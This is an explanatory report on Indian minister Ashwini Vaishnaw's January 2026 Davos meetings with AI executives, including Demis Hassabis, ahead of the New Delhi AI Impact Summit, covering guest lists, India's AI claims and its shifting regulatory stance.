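# Ashwini Vaishnaw's meetings with AI leaders at Davos before the 2026 AI Impact Summit in New Delhi

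## The summit and the guests already announced before Davos

In January 2026 Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, met executives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, Google Cloud and IBM at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. He used the trip to promote his ministry's AI Impact Summit, which brought governments and technology companies to New Delhi from 16 to 20 February. How much the meetings achieved depends partly on who had already agreed to come. According to the Indian government, several of the best-known guests had agreed before he left for Switzerland.

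Vaishnaw is India's minister for electronics and IT, railways, and information and broadcasting, according to NeGD's *India to Showcase AI Impact, Sovereign Models and Safety Frameworks* (2026), a government notice about his days in Davos. The electronics and IT ministry, usually called MeitY, sets India's policy on AI and digital technology. It also oversees the IndiaAI Mission, a national programme that supports computing infrastructure, datasets, Indian-built models, training and start-ups, and that shaped the summit's themes, according to the Press Information Bureau's official backgrounder, *India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

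### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The British government convened the first summit in the series, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It focused mainly on existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. South Korea's 2024 summit kept a similar focus on safety. At France's AI Action Summit in February 2025, attention moved to governance and coordination among advanced economies (Krishnan, 2026, *India's AI governance push takes center stage at summit*). Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, co-chaired the Paris summit and announced there that India would host the next one. The New Delhi summit was the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

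As the summit's name changed from "safety" to "action" to "impact", its subject changed too. India wanted to talk about deploying AI in hospitals, farms, schools and offices, and about the business and investment that would pay for it. S. Krishnan, the secretary of MeitY and its most senior civil servant, told reporters in December 2025 that the move away from a first summit "primarily about AI safety" was constructive. Safety stayed on the agenda through "Safe and Trusted AI", one of seven working groups, alongside groups on jobs and skills, science, economic growth and access to computing power. Arnav Joshi, a technology lawyer, told Murali Krishnan that he found the shift interesting but wanted governments to keep committing to safety, fairness and legal accountability as common ground.

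The summits also grew. About 27 countries took part at Bletchley Park and 28 eventually signed its declaration, while more than 100 took part in some form in Paris. S. Krishnan gave these figures at the same December briefing, according to LexisNexis' *For AI summit in February, government eyes G20 levels of participation* (2025), which compares the scale of the Indian plans with that of the G20 summit India hosted in 2023. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Invites China to Participate in AI Impact Summit* explains that the series is not a formal intergovernmental grouping, that the host country decides who takes part, and that the New Delhi meeting aimed at long-term recommendations rather than immediate binding rules. India used its control over the guest list to court chief executives as well as presidents.

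### The programme and the place of company heads

The summit's dates changed as the event grew. In early December 2025, Indian diplomats were still inviting people for 19 and 20 February. By the end of the month, officials were giving the dates as 15 to 20 February, including a public innovation festival in central Delhi on the 15th. A government backgrounder issued on 21 January, while Vaishnaw was in Davos, gave the dates as 16 to 20 February at Bharat Mandapam, a convention complex in New Delhi.

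That agenda, which the government marked as tentative, included a week-long exhibition with more than 300 exhibitors from 30 countries. The organisers planned to publish casebooks on AI in health, energy, education and other fields on 17 February, and to hold a research symposium and the summit dinner on the 18th. A council meeting of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that cooperate on AI policy, would follow on the 20th.

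The most important day for the guests was 19 February. PMIndia's *PM to inaugurate India AI Impact Summit 2026 on 19 February*, a notice on the prime minister's official website, gives the timetable. Modi would join the opening ceremony at about 9:40 am, where the French president, the UN secretary-general and several industry leaders would speak. From noon, heads of state, ministers and senior people from international bodies would present their priorities on AI at a leaders' plenary. From 5:30 pm, Modi would join senior executives for a CEO roundtable on investment, research collaboration, supply chains and the deployment of AI systems.

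The roundtable's agenda largely explains why a government would want company heads at what had begun as a meeting of states. One reason is that a summit gives companies an occasion to announce more investment. Daily Sabah's *India hosts major AI summit, gathers top tech executives* reports that Google, Microsoft and Amazon had already committed a combined $68 billion to AI and cloud infrastructure in India up to 2030.

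The other reason was India's political aim for the event, which officials called "democratising" AI. According to Northeast Herald's *Big tech bigger diplomacy India invites China to AI Impact Summit*, S. Krishnan described a worry among governments that AI would end up in a few places, "controlled by a small set of companies", and said all countries should have access to computing power, models and data. The companies whose chief executives India invited to dinner own much of what it wanted shared, and governments could not share it by declaration without the companies' cooperation.

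Apar Gupta, founding director of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, criticized the summit's design. He told Murali Krishnan that it "treats global tech companies as equals to national governments", and that this made it normal for AI firms to shape the rules that govern them. The timetable partly supports his criticism. Executives were to share the opening stage with a president and the head of the UN, and had their own session with the prime minister, but the plenary on governance was for states and international bodies.

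### The briefing of 29 December 2025

Three weeks before Davos, S. Krishnan told reporters in New Delhi who was coming. The fullest account of the briefing is a report by the Press Trust of India (PTI), a news agency, which ran as The Week's *PM to inaugurate expo opening ceremony of India AI Impact Summit*. Krishnan said that the organisers had confirmations from seven people:

- Bill Gates, co-founder of Microsoft and chair of the Gates Foundation
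- Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory
- Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models
- Shantanu Narayen, chief executive of the software company Adobe
- Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business software company Salesforce
- Cristiano Amon, chief executive of the chip designer Qualcomm
- Raj Subramaniam, chief executive of the delivery company FedEx

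Only two of the seven, Hassabis and Amodei, ran companies at the front of AI research. The evidence for three other executives was weaker, because nobody had said on the record that they had accepted. PTI's unnamed "sources" said that Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Lip-Bu Tan of Intel were widely expected, as were the presidents of France and Brazil. New India Abroad's *Indian PM Modi to inaugurate India AI Impact Summit*, a second account of the briefing, attributes the expectation about Huang to "officials".

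The word "confirmed" needs some care because it came from the host, who had an interest in a long list. The account that LexisNexis carried is more guarded about the companies, mentioning Anthropic and Google DeepMind and then "tentative confirmations from other leading players". Not all of the guests the organisers had announced came in the end.

Krishnan also said that about 50 chief executives and founders had confirmed, and that he expected the number to rise substantially after the holidays. New India Abroad reported "more than 50", along with over 100 senior academics. Krishnan named seven of the business guests, which left more than 40 unidentified, and some of the executives Vaishnaw was to meet in Davos could have been among them. Krishnan's forecast also means that the ministry was counting on new acceptances in January whether or not Vaishnaw went to Davos.

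The figures announced after Davos do not show whether the meetings there had an effect, although the number of guests seems to have doubled in a month. On 30 January Vaishnaw told a press conference that over 100 global leaders, including chief executives, would take part, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026 to be held at Bharat Mandapam* (2026). In December Krishnan had already said that more than 100 AI leaders, including other senior executives and chief scientists, were likely to attend the main sessions. The two men were counting different groups, or the same group with different degrees of confidence.

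By December, India had invited around 140 countries and expected more than 100 to take part, 15 to 20 of them represented by a head of state or government and more than 50 by ministers. China was invited, as it had been to the earlier summits.

India wanted a declaration that all of these governments could accept. Krishnan called a consensus declaration an important outcome and said that one aim was "to get everyone on board". He hoped it would support wider access to AI resources and the inclusion of poorer countries. He also wanted a framework for governing AI that would suit countries with either heavy or light regulation and guard against the technology's dangers without losing its advantages. The summit closed with a New Delhi Declaration. Krishnan spoke of it as a leaders' declaration for governments to agree on, so the executives had to contribute through what they said on stage and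 what they announced.

### How India invited the companies

Governments received formal invitations, while companies were approached less formally, through embassies, consulates, trade associations and personal meetings. By the end of December, around 300 pre-summit events had taken place, 57 of them abroad in more than 25 countries. Some of the events in the United States were for technology companies.

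India was promoting the summit in the United States by 7 November 2025, when its Seattle consulate held a preview event with two US congressmen and chief executives of local technology firms. Outlook India's *India Invites US CFOs At AI Impact Summit 2026* describes the event and reports that India also invited the finance chiefs of American companies. On 4 December, the Indian consulate in San Francisco and a local foundation organised a lunch in California about the summit, which Abhishek Singh, the MeitY official who heads the IndiaAI Mission, attended (Consulate General of India, San Francisco, 2025).

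A larger conference in Silicon Valley drew speakers from most of the companies India wanted at the summit. New India Abroad's *San Francisco event sets stage for New Delhi AI summit* lists, among others, Anthropic's head of global affairs, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, a senior vice president of Nvidia, a chief technology officer from OpenAI's business division and Google's chief technologist for learning and sustainability. Their presence shows that the companies knew about the summit and were talking to the officials in charge of it well before Davos, though none of these speakers could commit a chief executive to attend.

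In Washington, India's ambassador, Vinay Kwatra, presented the summit to American companies at an event held by the technology trade association ITI in early December. He described it as a chance to help build "open, safe, and equitable AI", drawing on India's scale and talent, according to IANS's *India positions Delhi AI Summit as a major global tech diplomacy moment*. A few days later he repeated the invitation at a roundtable arranged by a consulting firm, where the discussion turned to what companies could supply, from computing infrastructure to training, according to The Week's *Kwatra invites US industries to partner in India's AI journey* (2025). On 16 December India and France held another preview event, aimed at diplomats, at the United Nations in New York. The Press Information Bureau (2025) lists a junior Indian IT minister, France's ambassador for AI and the UN's technology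 envoy among those present.

Modi and Vaishnaw also dealt with some guests directly. Modi met Amodei in New Delhi in October 2025 to discuss Anthropic's expansion in India (narendramodi.in, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei meets Prime Minister*, 2025), and by late December Amodei was on the list of confirmed guests. The meeting may have helped, though Anthropic already had a business reason to come because it was expanding in a large market. Also in October, Vaishnaw invited Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister who had hosted the Bletchley Park summit, and announced the invitation on X (Asian Lite, *India invites Rishi Sunak to its AI summit in 2026*, 2025). He did much the same in Davos, where he mentioned the summit to people he met and posted about the meetings.

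### The meetings reported from Davos

The World Economic Forum met from 19 to 23 January. This report covers five meetings between Vaishnaw and technology executives. The dates below are when the posts and news reports appeared, and some of the meetings may have happened earlier.

- **20 January:** Vaishnaw posted on X about Google's commitment to India, as Republic Bharat's *Global Industry Sees India As Reliable Supply-Chain Partner* (2026) shows. He met Thomas Kurian, chief executive of Google Cloud, during the forum, according to NE Herald's *AI Impact Summit*, which gives no day for the meeting. The minister also spoke on a panel on the 20th.
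- **21 January:** The news agency ANI reported meetings with Arvind Krishna, chief executive of IBM, and Joel Kaplan, chief global affairs officer of Meta, in a story that ran as The Tribune's *Ashwini Vaishnaw meets IBM and Meta Chiefs at Davos*.
- **23 January:** ANI reported meetings with Hassabis and with Chris Lehane, chief global affairs officer of OpenAI, in Lokmat Times' *Look forward to continuing our conversation at Summit* (2026).

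Only some of the people Vaishnaw met in Davos had been named in December. Hassabis was on Krishnan's confirmed list. OpenAI's Altman was on the list of guests sources expected, but in Davos Vaishnaw met Lehane instead. Neither list included anyone from Meta or IBM.

Almost everything public about these conversations comes from the minister's side. ANI based its story on IBM and Meta on a post by Vaishnaw on X, and newspapers printed the agency's copy unchanged. The Tribune added a notice disclaiming responsibility for the text's accuracy, and Lokmat Times added one saying that no editor had reviewed it. NE Herald's account of the Kurian meeting reads like a government press release, including the honorific "Shri" before the minister's name, and the photograph of the two men in New India Abroad's *India showcases 3 key objectives of upcoming 'AI Impact Summit' at Davos* comes from Vaishnaw's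 own account. Five newspapers with the same story may therefore amount to one source. The posts and pictures are good evidence that the meetings took place and of what the minister wanted to say about them, but much weaker evidence of what the executives asked for or promised. For one of the five meetings, there is also a post by the executive himself, Hassabis.

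## What Vaishnaw told Davos about India and AI

In interviews and on a 45-minute panel in Davos, Vaishnaw argued that India would build AI as well as buy it, and could do so without matching American spending. A full transcript of the panel exists, but there is little record of his private conversations beyond posts and photographs.

### Three aims for the summit

Vaishnaw gave the summit three aims: impact, accessibility and safety. By impact he meant using AI to raise efficiency and productivity across the economy, according to the Free Press Journal's *India Showcases 3 Key Objectives Of Upcoming 'AI Impact Summit' At Davos* (2026). Accessibility meant AI that people in India and the rest of the Global South could afford. He compared this with the Unified Payments Interface, which lets Indians send money instantly between bank accounts by phone, and said the world was watching to see whether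 India could build something as cheap and as large for AI. For safety, he wanted India to build guardrails and technical protections.

Companies could easily support the first aim, since it would bring them more customers. The second was more awkward for them because Vaishnaw planned to make access cheap partly through sovereign models, which are developed in India and under its control. India was asking foreign AI companies to attend a summit where it would launch these alternatives to their products. The title of NeGD's notice mentioned sovereign models alongside impact and safety.

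### Who put India in the "second grouping"

The panel, "AI Power Play, No Referees", took place on the afternoon of 20 January. The World Economic Forum's *Davos 2026* (2026) introduced the session by describing leading AI nations racing to keep their dominance while new contenders rose. Ian Bremmer, president of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, moderated. Vaishnaw sat on the panel with Kristalina Georgieva, managing director of the International Monetary Fund (IMF); Khalid Al-Falih, Saudi Arabia's investment minister; and Brad Smith, president of Microsoft.

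Most of what the public heard about the session concerned one exchange, which is in the transcript accompanying Digital Watch's *AI Power Play, No Referees* (2026). Georgieva opened with the IMF's index of countries' readiness for AI, which covers physical infrastructure, workers' skills, the spread of AI through the economy, and regulation and ethics. She loosely sorted countries into those that make AI happen, those that watch it happen and those that wonder what is going on. She said the United States, Denmark and Singapore led the index, while China had strong capabilities but was too big to rank that high. She placed India and Saudi Arabia towards the upper end of emerging economies but did not assign either to a category.

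Bremmer himself put the United States and China in the first category. When he turned to Vaishnaw, he described India as "clearly in the second grouping that Kristalina's talking about" and asked how far such a country could set its own course without aligning with Washington or Beijing.

"Actually, clearly in the first group," Vaishnaw replied. He said that India was working on every layer of AI and that Stanford University ranked it third in the world. He also said he did not know what the IMF's criteria were, so he seems to have assumed that the classification was the IMF's.

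Later in the session, Al-Falih said Saudi Arabia also belonged in the first category. Georgieva replied, "I have not declared either India or Saudi Arabia in the second category," and accepted their claim. When Bremmer joked that everyone would be in the first category from now on, Georgieva said she would not go that far.

Many outlets nevertheless reported a clash between India and the IMF, including Outlook Business in *IT Minister Vaishnaw Rebuttles IMF’s ‘Second-Tier’ AI Country Remark on India*. The mistake is understandable, since Bremmer had invoked Georgieva and Vaishnaw had answered by questioning the IMF's criteria. The Indian broadcaster NDTV (2026) correctly named Bremmer as the source, but quoted him as saying "Tier 2 AI power", where the transcript has "second grouping".

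In an interview after the panel, *'It Was The Moderator'* (NDTV, 2026), Georgieva said "the moderator was speculating". She called the episode a "small hiccup" and India "one of the major forces in developing AI". She was already planning to attend the summit. In her speech there on 19 February, *A Global Vision for Indian AI* (Georgieva, 2026), she recalled how Indian drug makers had cut the price of HIV treatment for poor countries, and urged India to share "practical Indian AI" in the same way.

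The ministry presented Vaishnaw's side of the argument in its notice about the panel, which it headed *India in first bouquet of AI Nations, focused on diffusion and ROI* (Digital India, 2026).

### What the Stanford ranking measures

Vaishnaw told the panel that Stanford ranked India third for AI "penetration" and "preparedness" and second for talent. NDTV and other outlets traced the third place to *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (2025), where it is India's overall rank. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI published the tool in November 2025 to compare countries' AI activity. It combines indicators in seven areas: research, talent, infrastructure, economic impact, policy, responsible AI and public opinion. The 2025 edition uses data from 2024, so it does not cover the year before Davos.

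Business Today's *Global AI race* (2025) gives the scores of the top three, and Republic World (2025) adds those of South Korea and the United Kingdom.

| Country | Score | Share of the US score |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 78.6 | 100% |
| China | 36.95 | 47% |
| India | 21.59 | 27% |
| South Korea | 17.24 | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 16.64 | 21% |

India ranked third with little more than a quarter of the American score, about 15 points behind China and about 4 ahead of South Korea. Grouped by score, India fits better with South Korea and the United Kingdom than with the two leaders, which is close to what Bremmer had said. NDTV also noted that India still lagged the United States and China in investment and cutting-edge development.

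India's third place is also fairly sensitive to Stanford's scoring method. AI Spectrum India's *India ranks third in Global AI Vibrancy Index* reports that Stanford cut the number of scored indicators from 42 to 23 between the 2024 and 2025 editions, and that small differences separate much of the top 20. NDTV and Republic World reported that India had risen from seventh place in a year. But the list Stanford published in 2024 ranked India fourth, behind the United Kingdom, according to Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024). The discrepancy may exist because Stanford recalculated the earlier year with the new method. Either way, some of the apparent rise could come from the change in method.

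The IMF and Stanford were also measuring different things. In Stanford's 2024 edition, several indicators were totals, such as private investment and the number of research papers (Stanford HAI, *Global AI Power Rankings*, 2024; Campus Technology). Totals favour large countries, while the IMF's index works against them, if Georgieva's remark about China is a guide. India has an even larger population than China, so it could do well on Stanford's ranking and less well on the IMF's index without either being wrong. Stanford's ranking gave Vaishnaw a good answer to anyone who thought India a minor player, but it was weaker support for his claim that India belonged in the first group.

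### The five layers

His other argument did not depend on a ranking. AI, Vaishnaw said, has five layers, and India was making "very good progress" in all of them:

- **Applications** are the products and services that people and businesses use. Vaishnaw expected India to become probably the world's biggest supplier of these, with its IT companies learning how a client's business works and fitting AI to it.
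- **Models** are the trained systems underneath, such as those that write text. He said India already had a "bouquet" of them in use in several sectors.
- **Chips** do the calculations. The Free Press Journal reported his figure of 24 Indian start-ups designing chips, 18 of them with venture capital.
- **Infrastructure** means data centres and the computing power inside them.
- **Energy** is the electricity that they consume. He gave the panel no details about this layer.

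The scheme suits India because it favours breadth. With its huge IT services industry, many chip designers and growing number of data centres, India can point to work in every layer, even if other countries lead in most of them. But working on a layer is much easier than being among the best at it, and Vaishnaw went from claiming the first to claiming the second without explaining why. Al-Falih made a similar case on the same stage, describing Saudi investment in data centres, applications and an Arabic language model.

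The layers also help explain why the minister met so many companies. In an interview with the business site Moneycontrol on 22 January, which Storyboard18 summarised, he said that practically every company he had met in Davos was optimistic about India. He gave three reasons: its technical talent, its role in delivering AI services to the world, and the work Indian engineers already did on complex chips for Nvidia, Google, Intel and AMD. These are plausible reasons for companies to expand in India, but Vaishnaw was describing other people's motives and had an obvious interest in making India sound attractive.

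### Can small models do 95% of the work?

Vaishnaw made his boldest claim about the model layer, telling the panel that "95% of the work" could be done with models of 20 billion or 50 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers in a model that are set during training and determine its output. A model with more of them can generally store more knowledge and handle harder problems, but it needs more memory and more calculation for every answer.

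Vaishnaw argued that businesses earn a return on AI by using it, so the winner is whoever can deploy the cheapest system that does the job. A 50-billion-parameter model could run on one GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computing. A 30-billion-parameter model, which he thought good enough for 80% of the work, did not need a GPU. He suggested that companies building very large models might go bankrupt.

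The hardware part of this is broadly right. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, a 50-billion-parameter model needs about 100 gigabytes of memory, which fits on some of the largest GPUs. Compressing it to one byte per parameter halves that, usually with a small loss of quality. Smaller models can run on ordinary processors, though more slowly. But each GPU can serve only a limited number of people at once, so a service for millions of users would need a great many.

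Vaishnaw cited no study for the 95% figure, and it is not clear what it is 95% of. In the transcript he says "work", while NDTV reported "real-world use cases" and Outlook Business reported work that generates economic value. These definitions could give very different numbers. If a company uses AI to answer 95 routine customer queries and to help design five products, a small model might handle 95% of the requests but produce a much smaller share of the economic value.

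There is a reasonable case for the general idea. Much of the work offices want from AI is narrow and repetitive, such as sorting documents, translating forms or answering standard questions, and a small model trained for one of these jobs may do it well. India also has limited money, computing power and energy. On those grounds, the Government of India's *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of the Economic Survey, concludes that "pursuing scale for its own sake is neither efficient nor necessary", and recommends building from the bottom up, sector by sector. That argument is based on India's limited resources and would hold even if the true figure were 70%. Vaishnaw also said that early live tests of Indian models had given "very encouraging" results, but he did not publish any.

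India's own plans don't fit this claim well. Chakravorty's *India to See Up To $150 Bn AI Infrastructure Investments in 2026* reports that Vaishnaw said in a television interview in Davos that the country would eventually develop 12 foundational models of between 50 and 120 billion parameters. The smallest would be at the top of the range he had called sufficient for nearly everything, and the largest would be more than twice that size. The models were still meant to run on fairly small clusters of GPUs, so cost remained a concern, but the government evidently saw some value in larger models.

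Any fixed percentage is also a problem because the work people give to AI depends on what AI can do. When larger models can do harder jobs, people begin to ask for those jobs, and the share of work that a small model can cover may fall even if the small model has not become worse.

Vaishnaw also argued that large models give their owners no geopolitical power. If a country with a very large model threatened to switch it off, he said, India could let it, because India's own models would cover 95% of its needs. Pranjal Sharma, an Indian columnist in the audience, cited a company in India that had lost its digital services within seconds, and asked how serious the threat was. Bremmer passed the question to Smith, who favoured agreements between countries to rule out such cut-offs. Sharma's example supports having a domestic fallback. Whether the fallback would be good enough depends on the same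 unsupported 95% figure, and on whether the remaining 5% includes things a country cannot do without, such as defending its networks against attackers who have better models.

### Shared chips, trained people and promised money

Vaishnaw called the availability of GPUs "the biggest constraint" on spreading AI through India, although he thought most AI work could run on one GPU or none. Both can be true because training a model takes far more computing power than running it. The government responded with a common pool of 38,000 GPUs. Private companies supply the chips through a public-private partnership, and the government subsidises their use by students, researchers and start-ups. Vaishnaw said this cut the price to about a third of what users pay in most countries, and he contrasted the arrangement with that in rich countries where big technology companies control access.

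The number of chips in the pool shows how much computing power India could offer, not how much people have used. Shivangi Nadkarni, an executive who writes on digital trust, cites government figures in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026) showing that the government had approved 9.3 million GPU hours for 237 projects by late July 2026. All 38,000 GPUs running around the clock could supply those hours in about ten days. The figure may not include every allocation, particularly those to companies building sovereign models, but it suggests that the pool was still far from reaching the "entire population" to which Vaishnaw had said it was open.

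He also described a programme to train 10 million people in AI skills, which he said was already under way, and asked companies in Davos to help write the courses. Georgieva had just told the panel that the IMF estimated AI would affect 40% of jobs worldwide and 60% in advanced economies, and that she was particularly worried about young people looking for their first job. Vaishnaw did not say how many people had finished the training or what it covered. A short introduction to chatbots and a year of engineering would both count towards the 10 million, but would affect India's IT industry very differently.

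Vaishnaw said that India had secured commitments of $70 billion for AI infrastructure and would probably get $50–80 billion more over the next 12 months. Headlines used the upper end of the combined $120–150 billion. Nearly all of the $70 billion was probably money that Google, Microsoft and Amazon had already promised. Chakravorty lists $15 billion for a Google data centre hub, more than $20 billion from Microsoft and $35 billion from Amazon.

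That gave Vaishnaw a reason to court the companies beyond securing their attendance at the summit. But investment pledges are plans to spend, usually over several years, so even if the forecast proved exactly right, India would not have received $150 billion of data centres by the end of 2026. The forecast also set a public target for the summit, less than a month away, where Vaishnaw expected companies to announce more.

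### From "techno-legal" safeguards to an AI law

Near the end of the panel, Bremmer asked Vaishnaw about regulation. The minister said that India followed a "techno-legal approach", by which he meant technical tools backed by rules. He argued that a government cannot rely on laws alone and needs tools to reduce bias in AI systems and to detect deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) accurately enough for a court to accept the result. He also mentioned using "unlearning" to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model before a business uses the model.

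This approach makes sense, because a ban on deepfakes does little if nobody can prove that a video is fake. But it depends on tools that Vaishnaw described as still in development, and he did not say what a company would have to do in the meantime or what would happen if it refused.

When AI executives met Vaishnaw in Davos in January, India offered them a large market and had no AI act, and the government was not planning one. MeitY had published guidelines on 5 November 2025 with principles for managing the technology. In December S. Krishnan, the ministry's secretary, said that the government preferred to use existing laws, such as the data protection act, and would avoid new ones unless absolutely necessary, according to Storyboard18's *India unlikely to rush new AI regulations* (2025). Three days after that report, the government told the upper house of parliament that India did not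 need a single AI law at that stage.

This changed within months of the summit. In April 2026 the government set up a high-level group of ministries, supported by a committee of experts, to coordinate AI policy. By early July S. Krishnan was saying that existing laws had dealt with the first problems but India might need a dedicated law as the risks evolved, as Kumar reported in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (2026). On 9 July he said the ministry would consult interested groups and begin drafting, according to Nadkarni.

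On 8 October Vaishnaw went further, saying that the time had come to regulate AI (*‘Time has come’*, Business Today, 2026) and promising a consultation paper within a month. He called safety "the most important point", with deepfakes a particular concern. According to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), he still said that "we have to bring a techno-legal solution" and expected industry to take the main responsibility for dealing with the risks.

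On 23 October he told a conference in New Delhi that the risks of AI had crossed a "threshold" and legislation was now needed, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). He said a consultation paper would come in the "coming weeks". He also wanted the countries with the top three or four AI ecosystems, which would include India if one accepts the Stanford ranking, to agree on principles for evaluating the technology. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) notes that he proposed no specific obligations for companies and did not explain why he had changed his mind.

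Vaishnaw's view of how regulation should work had changed less than the government's view of whether a law was needed. In Davos in January, he had said that a law alone would not be enough. That left room for one, but his remarks did not suggest that he was about to propose it.

The consultation paper had not appeared by 6 December 2026, about four weeks after the original deadline. The ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026), which reported it in the context of worldwide concern about AI and encryption. In January, Vaishnaw had told the panel that India could manage if another country switched off its largest models, but he had said much less about what India would do if those models remained available and kept improving.

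## Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind

Demis Hassabis is a British computer scientist and neuroscientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Google later bought the company, and Hassabis was chief executive of Google DeepMind when he met Vaishnaw in Davos.

### What the two men posted

Both men wrote about the meeting on X, and an ANI report carried by Asianet Newsable quotes both posts. Vaishnaw wrote that he had met Hassabis and OpenAI's Chris Lehane, discussed India's "growing role in shaping AI for global good", and encouraged "active participation" in the summit. In a post addressed to the minister, Hassabis wrote that he had enjoyed their discussion of AI's potential to benefit humanity and of India's "important role" in it, and was "looking forward to continuing our conversation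 at the Summit!"

Both posts were general. Neither man mentioned a project, a sum of money or a policy that he wanted the other to support.

ANI went further than the posts, reporting that Hassabis had "confirmed his participation" in the summit and that the talks had centred on India's strategic position in AI and on what the technology could do about global problems. It also said Vaishnaw had stressed the need for "collaborative frameworks" and presented the summit as a way for companies to engage with India's digital infrastructure. ANI gave no source for these details, so they are weaker evidence than the posts. They may have come from the ministry, or a writer may have expanded on the posts.

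Neither man said in his post which day they met, but the meeting most likely took place between 19 January, when the forum opened, and 22 January. Lokmat Times had the ANI report online by 10:15 am Indian time on 23 January, which was 5:45 am in Davos.

According to Storyboard18, Hassabis told Moneycontrol in Davos on 20 January that India should concentrate on applied AI and work closely with existing providers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. He thought the world already had enough of those providers. Vaishnaw was in Davos promoting sovereign models, and his government had chosen about 12 companies to develop Indian foundation models.

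Hassabis had a commercial interest in this advice. Google is one of the existing providers, and he told Moneycontrol that India was its largest market by number of users. But some prominent Indians held a similar view. Nandan Nilekani, chairman of the IT company Infosys, has argued that India should lead the world in uses of AI and not compete to build large language models. By contrast, Vivek Raghavan, co-founder of Sarvam AI, one of the companies the government selected, has warned that India could become a "digital colony" without models of its own.

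Hassabis and Vaishnaw agreed about applications, which the minister expected to be India's greatest strength. Neither said publicly that they had discussed whether India should build the underlying models.

### Had Hassabis already agreed to come?

Hassabis had almost certainly agreed to come weeks before the meeting, although ANI's word "confirmed" suggests that the meeting secured his attendance. At the December briefing that The Week reported, S. Krishnan had named him as a confirmed guest.

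In the interview on 20 January, Hassabis told Moneycontrol that he had never visited India and was looking forward to the summit and to meeting DeepMind's team there. Unless he met Vaishnaw right at the start of the forum, the post on X was therefore not the first time he had publicly said he was looking forward to the event.

The post could still have helped India in other ways, and the evidence is strongest for publicity. ANI distributed Hassabis's words to newspapers, and Lokmat Times based its headline on them. Praise for India from a Nobel laureate who runs a leading AI laboratory is also worth more to a host than the minister's own account of the same meeting.

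It might also have made it harder for Hassabis to withdraw. A guest who has told a minister in public that he will see him at the summit probably finds it more awkward to cancel than one whom an official has only announced. Bill Gates, who was on the same December list, pulled out hours before his keynote, according to DW. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whom officials had expected, also cancelled.

But there is no sign that Hassabis was thinking of cancelling, and he had other reasons to go. Google had a large research office in Bengaluru and more users in India than anywhere else, and DeepMind was about to announce a partnership with Indian government bodies. He would very likely have gone even without the meeting in Davos.

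### Bengaluru and New Delhi

Hassabis's first stop with a known date was the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru, where he spoke with its director, Govindan Rangarajan, on 17 February. He may have reached India earlier, since he later told the summit that he had spent "some time" in the city beforehand. He was in New Delhi by the next morning, when ANI reported his remarks there (*AI most transformative tech of human history; Summit comes at critical moment*, Lokmat Times, 2026).

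IISc's *FIRESIDE CHAT*, a transcript of the Bengaluru event, records Hassabis defining artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he used throughout the week, as a system with all the cognitive abilities that humans have. He proposed testing for it by training a system only on knowledge available up to about 1911, then seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. He said that existing systems could not do this and that one that could was still a few years away.

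The moderator, Varun Mayya, raised a more immediate worry for India, which by his figure exports more than $200 billion of IT services. AI was getting better at writing software, and he asked what the people who write it now should do. Hassabis told engineers to become extremely good at using AI tools. He thought one engineer could probably do ten times as much with them, and that people would found start-ups that had not been possible before.

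That is sensible advice for an individual engineer, and it fits Vaishnaw's hope that Indian IT companies will supply the world with AI applications. The effect on the industry as a whole is less clear. If each engineer can do ten times the work, clients will need fewer of them unless they want far more software.

At the summit on 18 February, Hassabis described his message as "cautious optimism". He expected AGI in perhaps five to eight years and great benefits for science and medicine. He thought researchers would solve the technical risks given enough time and talent, but that the effect on society might be "the harder problem", according to Metro Vaartha's *AI to revolutionise science, medicine; societal challenges need global cooperation*.

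Hassabis said developers trained AI systems and then released them "frozen", although they would like the systems to keep learning from experience. He added that AI systems planned poorly over long periods, and could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still make mistakes in elementary maths (Mathrubhumi (2026)).

In his keynote on 19 February, Hassabis predicted AGI "maybe within the next five years" and compared its arrival to that of fire or electricity, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Demis Hassabis* (2026). He guessed that it would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, but did not explain how he arrived at those numbers. Five years was the lower end of the range he had given the day before, so the shorter forecast probably doesn't mean he had changed his mind.

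Hassabis spoke directly after Mukesh Ambani, who controls the conglomerate Reliance Industries, and said he was "especially proud" of a partnership with Reliance and its telecoms business, Jio, to offer Google's Gemini models across India. The partnership was a commercial version of the advice he had given in Davos, in that an Indian company would bring AI to Indian users, using Google's models.

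There seems to be no public record of a separate meeting between Hassabis and Modi. Modi met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on 18 February, and they discussed how the company could work with Indian students and professionals, according to PMIndia (2026). He held his CEO roundtable the next day, but the PMIndia (2026) post about it does not list the participants.

It is also unclear whether Hassabis and Vaishnaw continued their conversation, as Hassabis had said they would. In his keynote, Hassabis congratulated Modi and the Indian government on the summit but did not mention Vaishnaw.

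### From "minimum standards" to a US-led watchdog

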